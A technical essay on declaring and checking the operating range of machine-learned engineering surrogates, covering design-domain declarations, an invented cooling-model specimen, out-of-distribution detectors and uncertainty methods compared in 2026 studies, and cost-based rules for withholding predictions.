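Makers of automated vehicles declare an operational design domain, the conditions under which a driving system is designed to function. These can include road type, weather, time of day and traffic. The first United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, for example, limited such systems to 60 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate oncoming traffic. A later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. The car has to recognise when it is about to leave these conditions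 and ask the driver to take over.

A carmaker first decides where the system should operate and then has to gather evidence for all of those conditions. The main difference with a typical surrogate is that its developer often starts with whatever simulations are available and describes their range afterwards, so the range reflects the data rather than what users need the surrogate for. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has adopted the term "operational design domain" for learned components in aircraft, and its guidance also expects developers to define the domain before collecting data to match.

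Aviation also has a much older example of how to state limits that depend on each other. An airliner's structure has to withstand a load of at least 2.5 times its weight in a manoeuvre. But the wing can only produce that much lift at sufficient speed. If V is the aircraft's speed and V_s is the speed at which it stalls in level flight, the largest load it can reach before stalling is:

n = (V / V_s)²

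At 1.2 times the stalling speed, an aircraft can reach a load factor of at most 1.44, so a pilot who tries to pull 2.5 will stall. Engineers draw the limits as a curve on a chart of speed against load, because separate entries for speed and load would allow this manoeuvre.

### Frames for simulation models

Simulation researchers use Bernard Zeigler's term "experimental frame" for the conditions attached to a model, meaning those under which someone observes a system or experiments with it. In Zeigler's scheme, one component of the frame generates the inputs, another records the outputs, and a third, the acceptor, checks whether the conditions of the experiment still hold. The idea of having a program check the limits while the model runs is therefore about as old as the idea of writing them down.

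Later researchers developed this into validity frames, which record the contexts in which a model gives valid results for particular properties of a real system. *Towards a Validity Frame of Multi-Modal Surrogate Models for Traffic Simulation* (Biglari, Gomes and Denil, 2025) extends the idea to learned surrogates and adds a process for changing the frame. If a model card included such a process, users could see what evidence the developer would need before widening a limit, as NRC and EPRI did when new fire tests let them raise the permitted flame length.

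Biglari and colleagues try this out on traffic in Wilrijk, a district of Antwerp. They trained one surrogate on light traffic and another on heavy traffic, each to predict how long cars will wait over the next 500 seconds. They want the two frames to cover all the conditions the system will meet and to overlap as little as possible, so that it is always clear which model applies. With so little overlap, however, engineers can't compare the two models on the same case near the boundary, where a comparison would be most informative.

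Covering every combination of conditions is impossible. The district that Biglari and colleagues study has 186 traffic lights with at least three phases each, which gives more than 10⁸⁸ combinations before counting differences in timing. They therefore use representative data and concentrate on the busiest junctions. All their data come from a traffic simulator, so in practice their frames describe a training range. They would need measured waiting times to turn it into an operating envelope.

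### Files that other programs can read

A limit stated only in a PDF helps only if somebody reads it. If the limit is also in a file with named fields, a program can check each new design against it.

Dang, Heiniger-Schell and Lupascu (2026), in *PAC Studio Machine Learning*, describe a tool that creates such a file automatically. The tool analyses measurements of radioactive atoms in solids, which reveal the electric and magnetic fields around the atoms. Before training a model, the user chooses a range for each physical quantity, such as an electric frequency from 20 to 180 MHz. The software simulates the training data within those ranges and saves the ranges in a separate file and in the model card. Dang and colleagues state that users must treat predictions outside these ranges as extrapolations.

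Automating parts of a model card seems to work better than relying on developers to write them. Liang and colleagues found a section on environmental impact in only 639 cards, and model-building tools had apparently written 542 of those sections automatically. Software for training surrogates could record the minimum and maximum of every input in the same way. NVIDIA has a tool that goes further, using a language model to draft the card and its subcards from a project's documents, but it can only include limits that are already in those documents.

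These programs can't supply the operating envelope. In the tests by Dang and colleagues, the models recovered the overall strength of a signal more easily than the frequencies at individual atomic sites, although both outputs have the same training ranges.

Engineers already exchange ranges through the Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI), a widely used open standard for moving a model from one simulation program to another. The exported package includes a file that lists the model's variables, with optional entries for each one's unit, minimum and maximum. The standard describes the minimum and maximum as the region in which the model is designed to operate. If a surrogate for car aerodynamics has a minimum speed of 20 m/s and a maximum of 50 m/s, the receiving program can detect that a request for 60 m/s is outside the range.

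That helps, but the entries are optional, and their usefulness depends largely on how the receiving program handles values outside the limits. FMI has no standard entry for the measured error or for the tests behind a limit, though a developer can add documents to the package. Each variable gets only one minimum and one maximum, so the format can't directly express a limit like the airliner's, where one value depends on another.

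### A specimen declaration

The following declaration is for an invented surrogate that predicts how much cooling an office will need. One input, the window share, is the fraction of the outside wall that is glass. Another, the solar heat gain coefficient, is the fraction of the sun's heat striking the glass that enters the room.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 2.1, trained 3 March 2026; declaration dated 20 March 2026 |
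| Output | Annual cooling demand in kWh per square metre of floor; no peak loads or room temperatures |
| Stated use | Comparing façades in early design, where an error of up to 15% is acceptable |
| Room depth | 5 to 12 m |
| Window share | 0.20 to 0.80 |
| Solar heat gain coefficient | 0.25 to 0.60 |
| Heat from people and equipment | 5 to 25 W per square metre of floor |
| Excluded combinations | Window share × solar heat gain coefficient above 0.25 |
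| Excluded features | Atria, double façades, movable outside blinds |
| Materials | Concrete floors 200 to 300 mm thick; timber floors not tested |
| Climate | Eight named temperate cities, weather from 2007 to 2021 |
| Code edition | Lighting set to the office limit in ASHRAE 90.1-2022; the result is not a compliance check |
| Evidence | 4,000 EnergyPlus runs for training, 600 for testing, and meter readings from 14 buildings |
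| Valid until | The next retraining, or a change in the version of EnergyPlus |

The developer reports the error separately for each region. "Solar share" means the fraction of the sun's heat on the whole wall that enters the room, which is the window share multiplied by the solar heat gain coefficient.

| Region | Error against EnergyPlus, in 90% of cases | Largest error against meters | Declared? |
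|---|---|---|---|
| Temperate, solar share up to 0.15 | Under 4% (310 cases) | 11% (9 buildings) | Yes |
| Temperate, solar share 0.15 to 0.25 | Under 7% (180 cases) | 14% (5 buildings) | Yes |
| Hot and humid, solar share up to 0.15 | Under 6% (110 cases) | No measurements | No |
| Any climate, solar share above 0.25 | No cases | No measurements | No |

The surrogate agrees with EnergyPlus in hot, humid cities about as well as it does elsewhere, but the developer leaves those cities out of the declared range because nobody has compared its predictions there with a real building. A user who only needs agreement with EnergyPlus could reasonably use the surrogate there anyway, since the table shows how closely the two agree. The measured errors in the declared regions are also less certain than they look, because they come from only five buildings and a sixth might be off by 20%.

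Companies could describe the stated use in a common vocabulary. *Simulation Credibility Assessment* (2025), a paper by Bosch and two other companies for the industry association prostep ivip, proposes four levels of credibility tied to a simulation's purpose, from predicting a trend to replacing physical tests in a product's final verification. Comparing façades would be near the bottom of that scale.

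The line on excluded combinations is the most useful. In the training designs, as in most real offices, large windows had glass that blocks much of the sun, and small windows often had clearer glass. The solar share therefore never exceeded 0.25, although both inputs covered a wide range. If an architect proposes a window share of 0.75 and a coefficient of 0.55, each value is within its own limits, but the solar share is 0.41, 65% more than in any case the developer tested. When the sun delivers 500 watts to each square metre of the wall, about 206 of those watts enter the room, compared with at most 125 in the tests.

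If the declaration had only the two separate limits, about 32% of the combinations they allow would have a solar share above 0.25. The problem grows quickly with the number of variables. Suppose that the tested designs fill the largest ellipse that fits inside the limits. With two variables, the ellipse covers 79% of the permitted rectangle. With six variables, the corresponding shape covers about 8% of the permitted space, and with ten it covers about 0.25%. Real data won't form an ellipse, but even when the minimums and maximums for ten variables are accurate, almost all the combinations they allow can still be untested.

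A developer can put the joint limit into an FMI file by adding the solar share to the model as a calculated variable with a maximum of 0.25. The materials and cities can be closed lists, so a user can't select a timber floor. Calculated variables only work for relationships the developer has noticed, and a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs to examine, as well as combinations of three or more.

It also works only for conditions that the surrogate takes as inputs. An office shaded by a tower across the street could pass every check in the specimen, because the surrogate has no input for neighbouring buildings and its developer did not think to exclude them.

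## Detecting that a design lies outside the range

Developers can check the conditions that a surrogate takes as inputs by comparing them with a limit, measuring a design's distance from the training data, or estimating the model's uncertainty. The last two methods catch some designs that a simple limit would miss, but they fail in less obvious ways. Several studies from 2026 measured how often they fail.

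### Limits on each input

The simplest check compares each input with its declared minimum and maximum. It takes almost no computation, and it gives the user a reason they can act on, for example that the vehicle is 12 metres long and the limit is 6.3 metres. But it misses unusual combinations of values that are each within their limits, like the façade in the specimen declaration with a window share of 0.75 and a solar heat gain coefficient of 0.55.

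A developer can catch many such combinations by checking whether a new design lies inside the convex hull of the training data. On a chart with two inputs, the hull is the shape of a rubber band stretched around all the training points. A design is inside the hull if it equals a weighted average of the training designs, using non-negative weights that add up to 1, and outside if no such weights exist. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) describes how a computer can test this by searching for the weights.

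Suppose the training façades fill the permitted region up to a solar share of 0.25. At a window share of 0.75, the hull ends at a coefficient of 0.35, so the façade with 0.55 is clearly outside. A façade with a window share of 0.60 and a coefficient of 0.45 is inside the hull, although its solar share of 0.27 exceeds 0.25, because the edge of the tested region curves inwards and the hull cuts straight across the curve. The error is small here, but a hull can include a large gap in the data in the same way.

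Optimisation researchers use the hull to stop a program from choosing designs that a learned model has no data for. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) traces the idea to 1994 and notes that it requires a lot of extra computation when there are many training points.

### When every input is an extrapolation

With many inputs, the hull has the opposite problem and excludes almost everything. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. A new point will almost certainly fall inside the hull of N earlier ones only if

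N > 2^(d/2) / d

The theorem holds exactly only as the number of inputs becomes very large, but it shows how fast the required number of points grows, from about 50 for 20 inputs to 670,000 for 50 and 11 trillion for 100.

Real data behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues described the pictures in a collection, about a million of them for training, by features from a trained network. With 10 randomly chosen features, about 90% of the test pictures were inside the hull of the training pictures. With 20 features 26% were, and with 30 only 1%. Since networks classify such pictures very well, the researchers conclude that being outside the hull is little indication of whether a prediction will be accurate. Forma's rapid wind mode takes half a million heights as input, so by this definition practically every site, flat or steep, is an extrapolation.

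*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) argues in response that counting inputs overstates the problem. Pictures vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, and a network's internal activity also stays close to a space with few dimensions, where the network may well be interpolating. The same is probably true of NVIDIA's 500 notchbacks, which have a huge number of surface points but are all versions of one car.

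Balestriero and colleagues anticipated part of this reply by showing that even data along a single curve remain outside the hull if the curve bends through many dimensions. A wind tool can have this problem with only two inputs. Programmers often enter a wind direction as its sine and cosine, which puts all directions on a circle. If the training directions are 10 degrees apart, a new direction halfway between two adjacent ones lies outside their hull by 0.4% of the circle's radius. The formal definition classifies this as extrapolation, although an engineer would rightly call it interpolation.

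Checking only whether a shape lies inside the hull is therefore not much use, and how far outside it lies matters more. *Over-parameterization* (2022) makes a similar point about pictures, where every test picture fell outside the hull but only by a limited amount. One remedy is to enlarge the hull by a margin. Another is to measure the distance to the nearest training design instead.

### Altair's similarity score

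Altair, an engineering software company, does this in PhysicsAI, its tool for training surrogates. Altair's *Similarity Score* gives the formula:

similarity = 1 − d / d_ref

Here d is the distance from the new design to the nearest training design, and d_ref is the distance between the two training designs that are farthest apart. The score is 1 when the new design is the same as a training design, and 0 when d equals d_ref. Altair warns that predictions for designs that score below 0 will probably be poor.

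If d is 4 and d_ref is 10, the score is 0.6. Suppose the developer then adds one training design that is far from all the others and from the new design, which doubles d_ref to 20. The score rises to 0.8, although the nearest training design is still 4 away and the new design is no better covered than before.

Even without an outlier, a score of 0 is a lenient threshold. If the score were applied to the lift surrogate from the discussion of stall, with distance measured in degrees, d_ref would be 10 because the training data ran from 0 to 10 degrees. At 18 degrees, d would be 8 and the score would be 0.2, which is still positive although the wing has already stalled. The score would become negative only above 20 degrees.

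A better reference would be the typical distance between a training design and its nearest neighbour. If that is 0.5, a new design at a distance of 4 is eight times as isolated as usual, which is a much clearer warning than 0.6. One outlier would hardly change the typical distance.

Altair shows no score when the training designs vary very little, because nearly every new design would then look extremely novel. It also cautions that the score can be abnormally low if the designs differ by no more than the irregularities of their meshes. These precautions are sensible, but they confirm that the score depends on the variety of the training set as well as the new design's closeness to it.

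### Ansys's confidence score

Ansys, which also makes simulation software, bases its score on uncertainty. According to Ansys' *Confidence Score*, its SimAI platform first computes an uncertainty for each training design. It then sets two points on a straight-line scale. The 5th percentile of those uncertainties gets a score of 1, and the 95th percentile gets two-thirds, which Ansys writes as 0.66. If u is the uncertainty for a new design, this amounts to:

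confidence = 1 − (1/3) × (u − u₅) / (u₉₅ − u₅)

with the result kept between 0 and 1. Suppose that u₅ is 1 and u₉₅ is 4. A new design with an uncertainty of 4 scores 0.67, one with 6.4 scores 0.40, and anything from 10 upwards scores 0. SimAI labels scores below 0.66 "Low" and those above it "High".

The score is defined so that about 5% of the training designs have low confidence. It is also relative, so doubling a model's uncertainty on every design would leave all its scores unchanged. Ansys therefore tells users that they generally can't raise the score across the whole design space, and refers them to a separate evaluation report for the model's accuracy.

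Ansys is unusually clear about the score's limits. It states that the score does not measure error, that 0.98 doesn't mean 98% accurate, and that users shouldn't always reject a prediction with a low score. The uncertainty depends on the distance to the training designs and on how much the outputs vary among nearby ones. A design surrounded by training data can therefore get a low score if the outputs there vary a lot, and a distant design can get a high one if the outputs look consistent. The second case is more worrying because the score could hide a failure like stall. Lift rises in almost a straight line up to 10 degrees, so data from that range are very consistent, and a score of this kind could stay high well into the stall.

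A developer could make either company's score more useful by testing the model on new designs and publishing the measured error for each band of scores. An engineer who saw a score of 0.7 could then look up how wrong the model had been on designs with similar scores.

### Three ways to estimate uncertainty

Researchers use several methods to attach an uncertainty to each prediction. Three are common enough that NVIDIA compared them for engineering surrogates.

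A Gaussian process assumes that outputs at nearby inputs are strongly correlated and that the correlation fades with distance. One standard formula for the correlation is:

k = (1 + √5 r + 5r²/3) e^(−√5 r)

where r is the distance divided by a length scale that the developer sets or the program learns. With a single training case and no noise, the standard deviation of the prediction is σ√(1 − k²), where σ is the spread expected before seeing any data. At a tenth of the length scale from the training case, this is 13% of σ. At one length scale it is 85%, and at three it is practically 100%. The uncertainty therefore grows with distance but levels off, whereas the actual error can continue to grow.

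Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty using dropout, a common training technique that switches off random parts of a neural network so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any one part. Developers normally turn dropout off after training. For Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on, run the same design perhaps 20 times and take the spread of the results as the uncertainty.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. They should agree where the data determine the answer, but may disagree elsewhere. Suppose five networks predict drag coefficients of 0.281, 0.284, 0.279, 0.283 and 0.283 for a car. Their mean is 0.282 and their standard deviation is 0.002. If the true value is 0.310, the error is 14 times the standard deviation because all five networks have similar errors, which can easily happen when they learn from the same data.

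A Gaussian process compares the new design with the training data, which dropout and ensembles do not do. For complex shapes, however, developers usually apply it to features computed by a neural network. If the network gives an estate car much the same features as a saloon, a Gaussian process trained on saloons will show little extra uncertainty for the estate car.

The methods also differ in how much computation they need. In NVIDIA's comparison, the Gaussian process needed one trained model and one run per design, dropout needed one model and 20 runs, and the ensemble needed five models and five runs. Only 20 or five runs give an imprecise estimate of the spread. For independent, normally distributed samples, the standard error of that estimate would be about 16% with 20 runs and 35% with five.

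### Fastbacks, notchbacks and estates

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, August 2026) reports NVIDIA's comparison. The researchers trained surrogates on 3,252 fastbacks, cars whose roof slopes down to the tail in one line, to predict the pressure and friction on the bodywork. They then tested the surrogates on 100 other fastbacks, 100 notchbacks and 100 estates.

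They measured detection with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar car has a higher predicted uncertainty than a randomly chosen fastback. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They also calculated a growth ratio by dividing the growth in uncertainty by the growth in error. A ratio below 1 means that the uncertainty grew less than the error.

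| Method | Body style | Change in pressure error | Change in uncertainty | Growth ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Notchback | +4.5% | +0.1% | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Notchback | +4.9% | −1.2% | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| Ensemble | Notchback | +3.7% | +0.7% | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Gaussian process | Estate | +23.5% | +3.9% | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Estate | +18.3% | +2.9% | 0.87 | 0.65 |
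| Ensemble | Estate | +34.6% | +10.8% | 0.82 | 0.88 |

None of the methods could tell notchbacks from fastbacks. Missing this shift did no harm, because the pressure error was only 4% to 5% higher on notchbacks than on fastbacks, and the average drag error was slightly lower for every model in the study. A detector that flagged every notchback would have scored much better, but it would have sent 100 designs to the solver even though their predictions were usable.

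Estates were easier to detect, and detecting them mattered more because the ensemble's average drag error rose from 5.7% on fastbacks to 9.9% on estates. The ensemble's AUROC of 0.88 still leaves many estates undetected. If the uncertainties of both groups followed normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold that flagged 5% of fastbacks would catch only about half of the estates. With dropout's AUROC of 0.65, it would catch about 14%. Dropout was the weakest detector of estates but made the most accurate predictions for them, so a buyer who looked only at detection would choose the wrong model for estates.

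Predicted uncertainties can be ranked correctly and still be the wrong size. On ordinary fastbacks, errors were typically 4.3 times as large as predicted with dropout, 3.1 times with the ensemble and 1.25 times with the Gaussian process. Tangsali and colleagues corrected this by multiplying each method's uncertainties by constants fitted on another 100 fastbacks. On estates, errors were then 1.06 times the predicted size for the ensemble, 1.13 times for dropout and 1.34 times for the Gaussian process. However, a constant can't improve the growth ratio, because it multiplies the uncertainties of familiar and unfamiliar cars equally.

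The researchers also tested whether uncertainty could help decide which cars to send to a solver. Within each body style, they sent the cars with the highest uncertainty first and measured the pressure error of the rest. They then did the same with a perfect ranking, based on the true errors. Averaged over every possible number of cars sent, the uncertainty ranking left an error that was higher by only 1 to 4% of the original error. Yet the researchers call the overall improvement modest, which suggests that even a perfect ranking wouldn't have helped much, presumably because cars of one body style have fairly similar errors. A mixed batch of fastbacks and estates would have been a more realistic test.

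The uncertainties were even less useful for drag, which is often what the designer wants. Their relationship with the actual drag errors was too inconsistent to rank the three methods. The estimated uncertainty also depends on whether errors at different points are treated as independent, because drag is a sum over the whole surface, where errors in the same direction add up and independent errors largely cancel. When Tangsali and colleagues dropped the assumption of independence and calculated drag separately for each network in the ensemble, the estimated uncertainty was 15 to 22 times as large.

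The results were better within a single car, where places with higher uncertainty tended to have larger errors, with rank correlations of about 0.55 to 0.73. An engineer could use a map of this uncertainty to see that the pressure near the rear edge of the roof, for example, needs checking, even if the average for the whole car gives no warning.

### Steeper angles and harder crashes

The same study tested the Gaussian process and dropout on flow round aerofoils. The training cases had angles of attack between about −2.5 and 12.5 degrees, and the test cases went up to 2.5 degrees beyond either end. Here the Gaussian process detected the shift well. Its epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from a lack of data, had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.77 for dropout.

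But after calibration on familiar angles, the Gaussian process's errors at the new angles were 4.7 times the predicted size. If those errors were normally distributed, an interval meant to contain 95% of the true values would contain about a third of them. An engineer could have used the uncertainty to recognize that a design was outside the range, but would have badly underestimated the errors by using it as an error bar.

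The growth ratio was 0.70, which on its own would make the errors only about 1.4 times the predicted size. The figure of 4.7 comes from squaring the ratio of error to uncertainty at each point before averaging, which gives great weight to points with a sizeable error and a tiny predicted uncertainty. There were probably many such points. Dropout's errors were 2.0 times the predicted size, but this is a doubtful advantage because its average error at familiar angles was already 18%, compared with 8.5% for the Gaussian process, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

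The third test used familiar designs. The researchers ran 150 simulations of a car's front-end crash, varying the thickness of 33 parts by up to 20%, and kept seven runs for the final test. In two of the seven, the structure's rebound dominated the motion, and the Gaussian process's error was 3.54 times as large as in the other five, but its uncertainty was practically the same. With dropout, the error was 1.77 times as large in those two runs, yet the uncertainty was lower.

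Across all seven runs, the Gaussian process looked well calibrated. Its 95% intervals contained 93% of the true displacements at selected points in the driver's and passenger's areas. This average doesn't show which runs contain the misses, and an engineer checking how far the footwell moves inwards would care most about the two bad runs. All 33 thicknesses were within their limits, so a limit check would have passed those runs too.

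### Five methods on one flow

A Gaussian process can look much better than this when the unfamiliar cases differ enough from the training data. *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues, 2026), presented at the ICCS computational science conference, tests a surrogate that replaces computationally demanding simulations of individual molecules in small parts of a flow. The team trained it on the swirls behind a cylinder and tested it on weaker swirls elsewhere in the same flow, on the simple flow between two sliding plates, and on random noise.

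They tried the three methods in NVIDIA's study and two more. Evidential deep learning trains the network to output the parameters of a probability distribution instead of a single value. The Laplace method estimates how far the trained weights could change before the network fits the data much worse. The table gives the AUROC for the first half of the surrogate, which compresses the flow into fewer numbers.

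| Method | Weaker swirls | Flow between plates | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Ensemble | 0.952 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Evidential | 0.615 | 0.718 | 0.783 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.610 | 0.550 | 0.649 |
| Laplace | 0.485 | Under 0.05 | 0.683 |

The Laplace method did far worse than chance on the flow between plates, giving this unfamiliar flow a lower uncertainty than the familiar one almost every time. Ebert and colleagues attribute this to the heavy simplifications they needed to make the method fast enough. They also set dropout to a very low rate, 0.001, to protect the model's accuracy, which left little randomness to measure.

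The rankings changed when the researchers added the second half of the surrogate, which predicts how the flow develops. The Gaussian process remained perfect and the evidential method rose to between 0.96 and 1.00, but the ensemble fell to between 0.54 and 0.72. The researchers think this happened because they trained all the second halves to work with one particular first half. A detector's test result may therefore not hold if the model around it changes.

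The perfect scores warrant some caution. Ebert and colleagues chose the Gaussian process's settings, including its length scale, to separate the familiar flow from the unfamiliar ones as clearly as possible. A toolmaker can't tune the settings this way for a shift nobody has thought of. Ebert and colleagues also point out that the Gaussian process rated the flow between plates as stranger than random noise, although it is one of the simplest flows. A surrogate might predict such a flow quite well, so some of these detections could be false alarms in practice.

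### Estimating the error itself

Predictions for the two crash runs were badly wrong even though the runs resembled the training data, while those for the unfamiliar notchbacks had no serious errors. An engineer needs to know whether the error is acceptable, and some methods try to determine this directly.

In *SmOOD*, a project by Polytechnique Montréal and the aircraft maker Bombardier, Ben Braiek, Tfaily and colleagues (2022) classed a design as out of distribution if the surrogate's error on it exceeded a chosen margin. They trained a second program to recognise such designs from the surrogate's local sensitivity, meaning how much its output changes when the inputs change slightly. Aircraft performance usually varies smoothly, so an abrupt change in the output suggests an error. The program caught about 85% of the high-error designs on average and sent them to the full simulation. It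 would probably miss the stall, however, because a surrogate that extends the lift line to 18 degrees has the same slope, and so the same sensitivity, there as at 5 degrees.

Another approach, which needs no solver result, is to substitute the prediction into the governing equations and measure how much it violates them. *NeuroForge* (2026) tested this by giving a cylinder to a surrogate trained only on aerofoils. The violations were larger than for aerofoils across the whole field, even far from the surface, so they indicated that the shape was unfamiliar. They didn't show where the prediction had failed, because although they were concentrated near the cylinder's surface, they were at least as concentrated near the surface of aerofoils that the surrogate predicted well.

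A small violation of the conservation laws doesn't prove that an answer is good. A perfectly uniform wind conserves mass and momentum everywhere, so a wind map that showed no effect from the buildings would pass the test except at their walls. *NeuroForge* therefore uses the check to detect local violations, not to judge overall correctness.

Nguyen, Serino and colleagues (2026), in *GeoQ*, a method from Los Alamos National Laboratory, estimate the error at a new design from known errors nearby. The starting point is a simple inequality. Suppose that neither the true output nor the surrogate's output can change by more than 1 unit for each unit of distance. If the surrogate's error is 2 at a known design, then at a distance of 3 it can be at most 2 + (1 + 1) × 3 = 8. Such worst-case limits are usually unknown or far too cautious, so GeoQ learns a more realistic correction in four steps:

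1. The program divides the training data into groups of similar designs.
2. It leaves out one group, trains a temporary surrogate on the rest, and measures its errors on the missing group. It repeats this for every group.
3. It trains a second model to predict how much larger the error is at a design than at its nearest neighbours with known errors, given the direction and distance to them and how sparse the data are. The training penalises an estimate that is too low 19 times as heavily as one that is too high, so the result should exceed the true error about 95% of the time.
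4. It compares each new design with the situations that arose in step 2. If the new design is too different from them, the program marks the error estimate itself as unsupported.

The second step automates the experiment suggested earlier for steep sites. The fourth step gives GeoQ a "safe region" and uses typical distances between neighbours instead of the largest distance in the data. This avoids the problem with Altair's d_ref.

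| Problem | Interval coverage, all cases | Cases in the safe region | Interval coverage in the safe region |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-variable test function | 80% | 58% | 100% |
| Chaotic wave equation | 87% | 90% | 89% |
| Ten-day weather forecast | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Mixing of two gases after a shock wave | 100% | 96% | 100% |

The safe region worked best on the one-variable function. The surrogate's training data covered the middle half of the range, and the program accepted slightly more than that half and rejected the rest, where the errors grew quickly. Intervals from an ensemble contained only 49% of the true values there, and intervals from dropout contained 15%. For the weather forecasts, the program accepted every case, so the safe region added no information, and the intervals still contained less than the intended 95% of the true values.

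GeoQ needs a carefully chosen number of groups. On the chaotic equation, interval coverage was 87% with five groups but 55% with two and 81% with 20. With two groups, each temporary surrogate has too little data, and with 20 the missing group is too similar to the rest to stand in for an unfamiliar design. Training the temporary surrogates brought the total time for the gas problem to 12.5 hours, compared with about one hour for dropout. Because the known errors come from the same solver as the training data, GeoQ estimates how far the surrogate differs from the solver but leaves out the solver's own error.

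### What familiar designs cannot teach

Better engineering may not remove all these failures. The usual methods look for high uncertainty or a large distance between a network's features. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that neither is the same as being out of distribution. They find that larger models, more data and better uncertainty estimates don't fix the mismatch. This criticism matters less to an engineer, because a warning about likely error is useful whether or not the design is technically out of distribution. But the crash runs show that the same methods can also fail to warn of likely error.

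Detection also has mathematical limits. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in general, no method can learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs if it sees only familiar ones during training. One reason is that the two kinds can overlap, and a detector can't tell which source an input came from if it could have come from either. Learning can be impossible even without overlap, and the paper concludes that nobody should expect a detector that works everywhere.

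Training data alone cannot establish that a new design is familiar. Suppose the data include columns with slendernesses of 100 and 102. Any engineer would call 101 familiar, because they assume that a column's behavior varies smoothly with slenderness. But the data are equally consistent with 101 being the one exception.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, replied by working out which assumptions make detection possible. They first strengthened the earlier negative result, proving that detection can remain impossible even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap and the amount of training data has no fixed limit. They then showed that detection becomes possible if a minimum distance separates the two kinds of input, or if they don't overlap and the probability of either kind varies smoothly. They suggest that detectors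 do well on standard tests because those tests happen to meet such conditions.

Engineering data only sometimes satisfy the assumption that designs outside the range are at least a minimum distance from those inside it. The assumption is reasonable for a coach, which is very different from any car in NVIDIA's data. But slopes and angles of attack vary continuously, so there is no gap between values just inside the range and values just outside it, such as 12.4 and 12.6 degrees. This usually matters little, because the error is still small near the boundary, but when a wing stalls or a column buckles, the physics can change with a small change in conditions.

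These theorems concern programs that learn only from familiar examples, but developers can also use what they already know, such as that slope matters in a wind tool. Forma's height maps have points 1.5 metres apart, so a difference of 0.9 metres between neighbouring points means a slope of about 31 degrees. A few lines of code could compare the steepest slope on a site with the steepest in the training data and show the user both numbers. A general detector could then check for differences that the developer didn't think to measure. Tangsali and colleagues recommend testing such detectors on the shifts that users are likely to cause, and checking that the uncertainty grows at least as fast as the error.

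## When to withhold an answer and what to run instead

A detector that misses half of the unfamiliar designs can still be worth using, depending on how often the surrogate is wrong, how serious the consequences of a wrong answer are, and what happens to flagged designs. Selective prediction, the study of models that can withhold an answer, began with machines for reading printed characters.

### Chow's rule

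In 1957 C. K. Chow worked out when a character-recognition machine should refuse to name a character. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, c for a refusal and 0 for a correct answer. If the most likely character has probability p, answering has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so the machine should refuse when 1 − p is greater than c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which c is 0.2. The machine then answers whenever p is above 0.8, whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, so the probabilities don't have to be exact as long as each one is on the correct side of the threshold.

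Almost every predicted drag coefficient is slightly wrong, whereas a program that reads characters gets each one either right or wrong. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) therefore counts a prediction as bad only if its error exceeds a chosen tolerance. It also separates two reasons to abstain. The first is novelty, when a design is too different from the training data, such as a steep site given to a tool trained only on flat ones. The second is ambiguity, when the model can't get the answer right even where it has plenty of data, for example because an input is missing, as with the office shaded by a tower in the cooling example. More simulations would help with the steep site but not with the shaded office.

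### Answer rate and selective risk

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, set out the definitions that most later work uses. A selective model has two parts. The function f makes a prediction for a design x, and the function g is 1 if the tool releases that prediction and 0 if it withholds it. The answer rate is the average of g:

φ = E[g(x)]

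Research papers call this "coverage", which is easy to confuse with interval coverage, the share of true values inside the predicted error intervals. The selective risk is the average loss among the released answers:

R = E[ℓ(f(x), y) g(x)] / φ

Here y is the true value and ℓ is the loss, which can be 1 for a bad prediction and 0 for an acceptable one.

Suppose a surrogate makes predictions for 100 designs and 10 of them are bad. A detector flags 20 designs, including 7 of the bad ones. The tool answers for the other 80, of which 3 are bad, so the error rate falls from 10% to 3.75%. It also withholds 13 usable predictions. A detector no better than chance would, on average, include only 2 of the bad ones in its 20 flags. That would leave 8 bad answers in 80, so the tool would withhold a fifth of its answers and the error rate would still be 10%.

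*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real detectors with a perfect one, which releases all the good predictions before any bad one. In this example, a perfect detector could answer for 90 designs without an error. Every further answer would be wrong, so at 95 answers the error rate would be 5.3%.

### What a mistake costs

Suppose a solver run costs 200 and a bad prediction costs 5,000 if nobody catches it. If a prediction has a probability p of being bad, releasing it costs 5,000p on average, and referring the design to the solver costs 200. The tool should therefore refer the design when p is greater than 200/5,000, or 4%, which is Chow's rule with c equal to 0.04.

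A developer can make a tool's answers more accurate by moving its threshold so that it answers less often. A plot of the error rate against the answer rate is called a risk-coverage curve. The table gives some points on this curve for the example detector, with the cost of each.

| Designs referred | Bad ones among them | Answer rate | Error rate of the answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
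| 0 | 0 | 100% | 10% | 50,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 90% | 5.6% | 27,000 |
| 20 | 7 | 80% | 3.75% | 19,000 |
| 40 | 9 | 60% | 1.7% | 13,000 |
| 60 | 10 | 40% | 0% | 12,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 0% | No answers | 20,000 |

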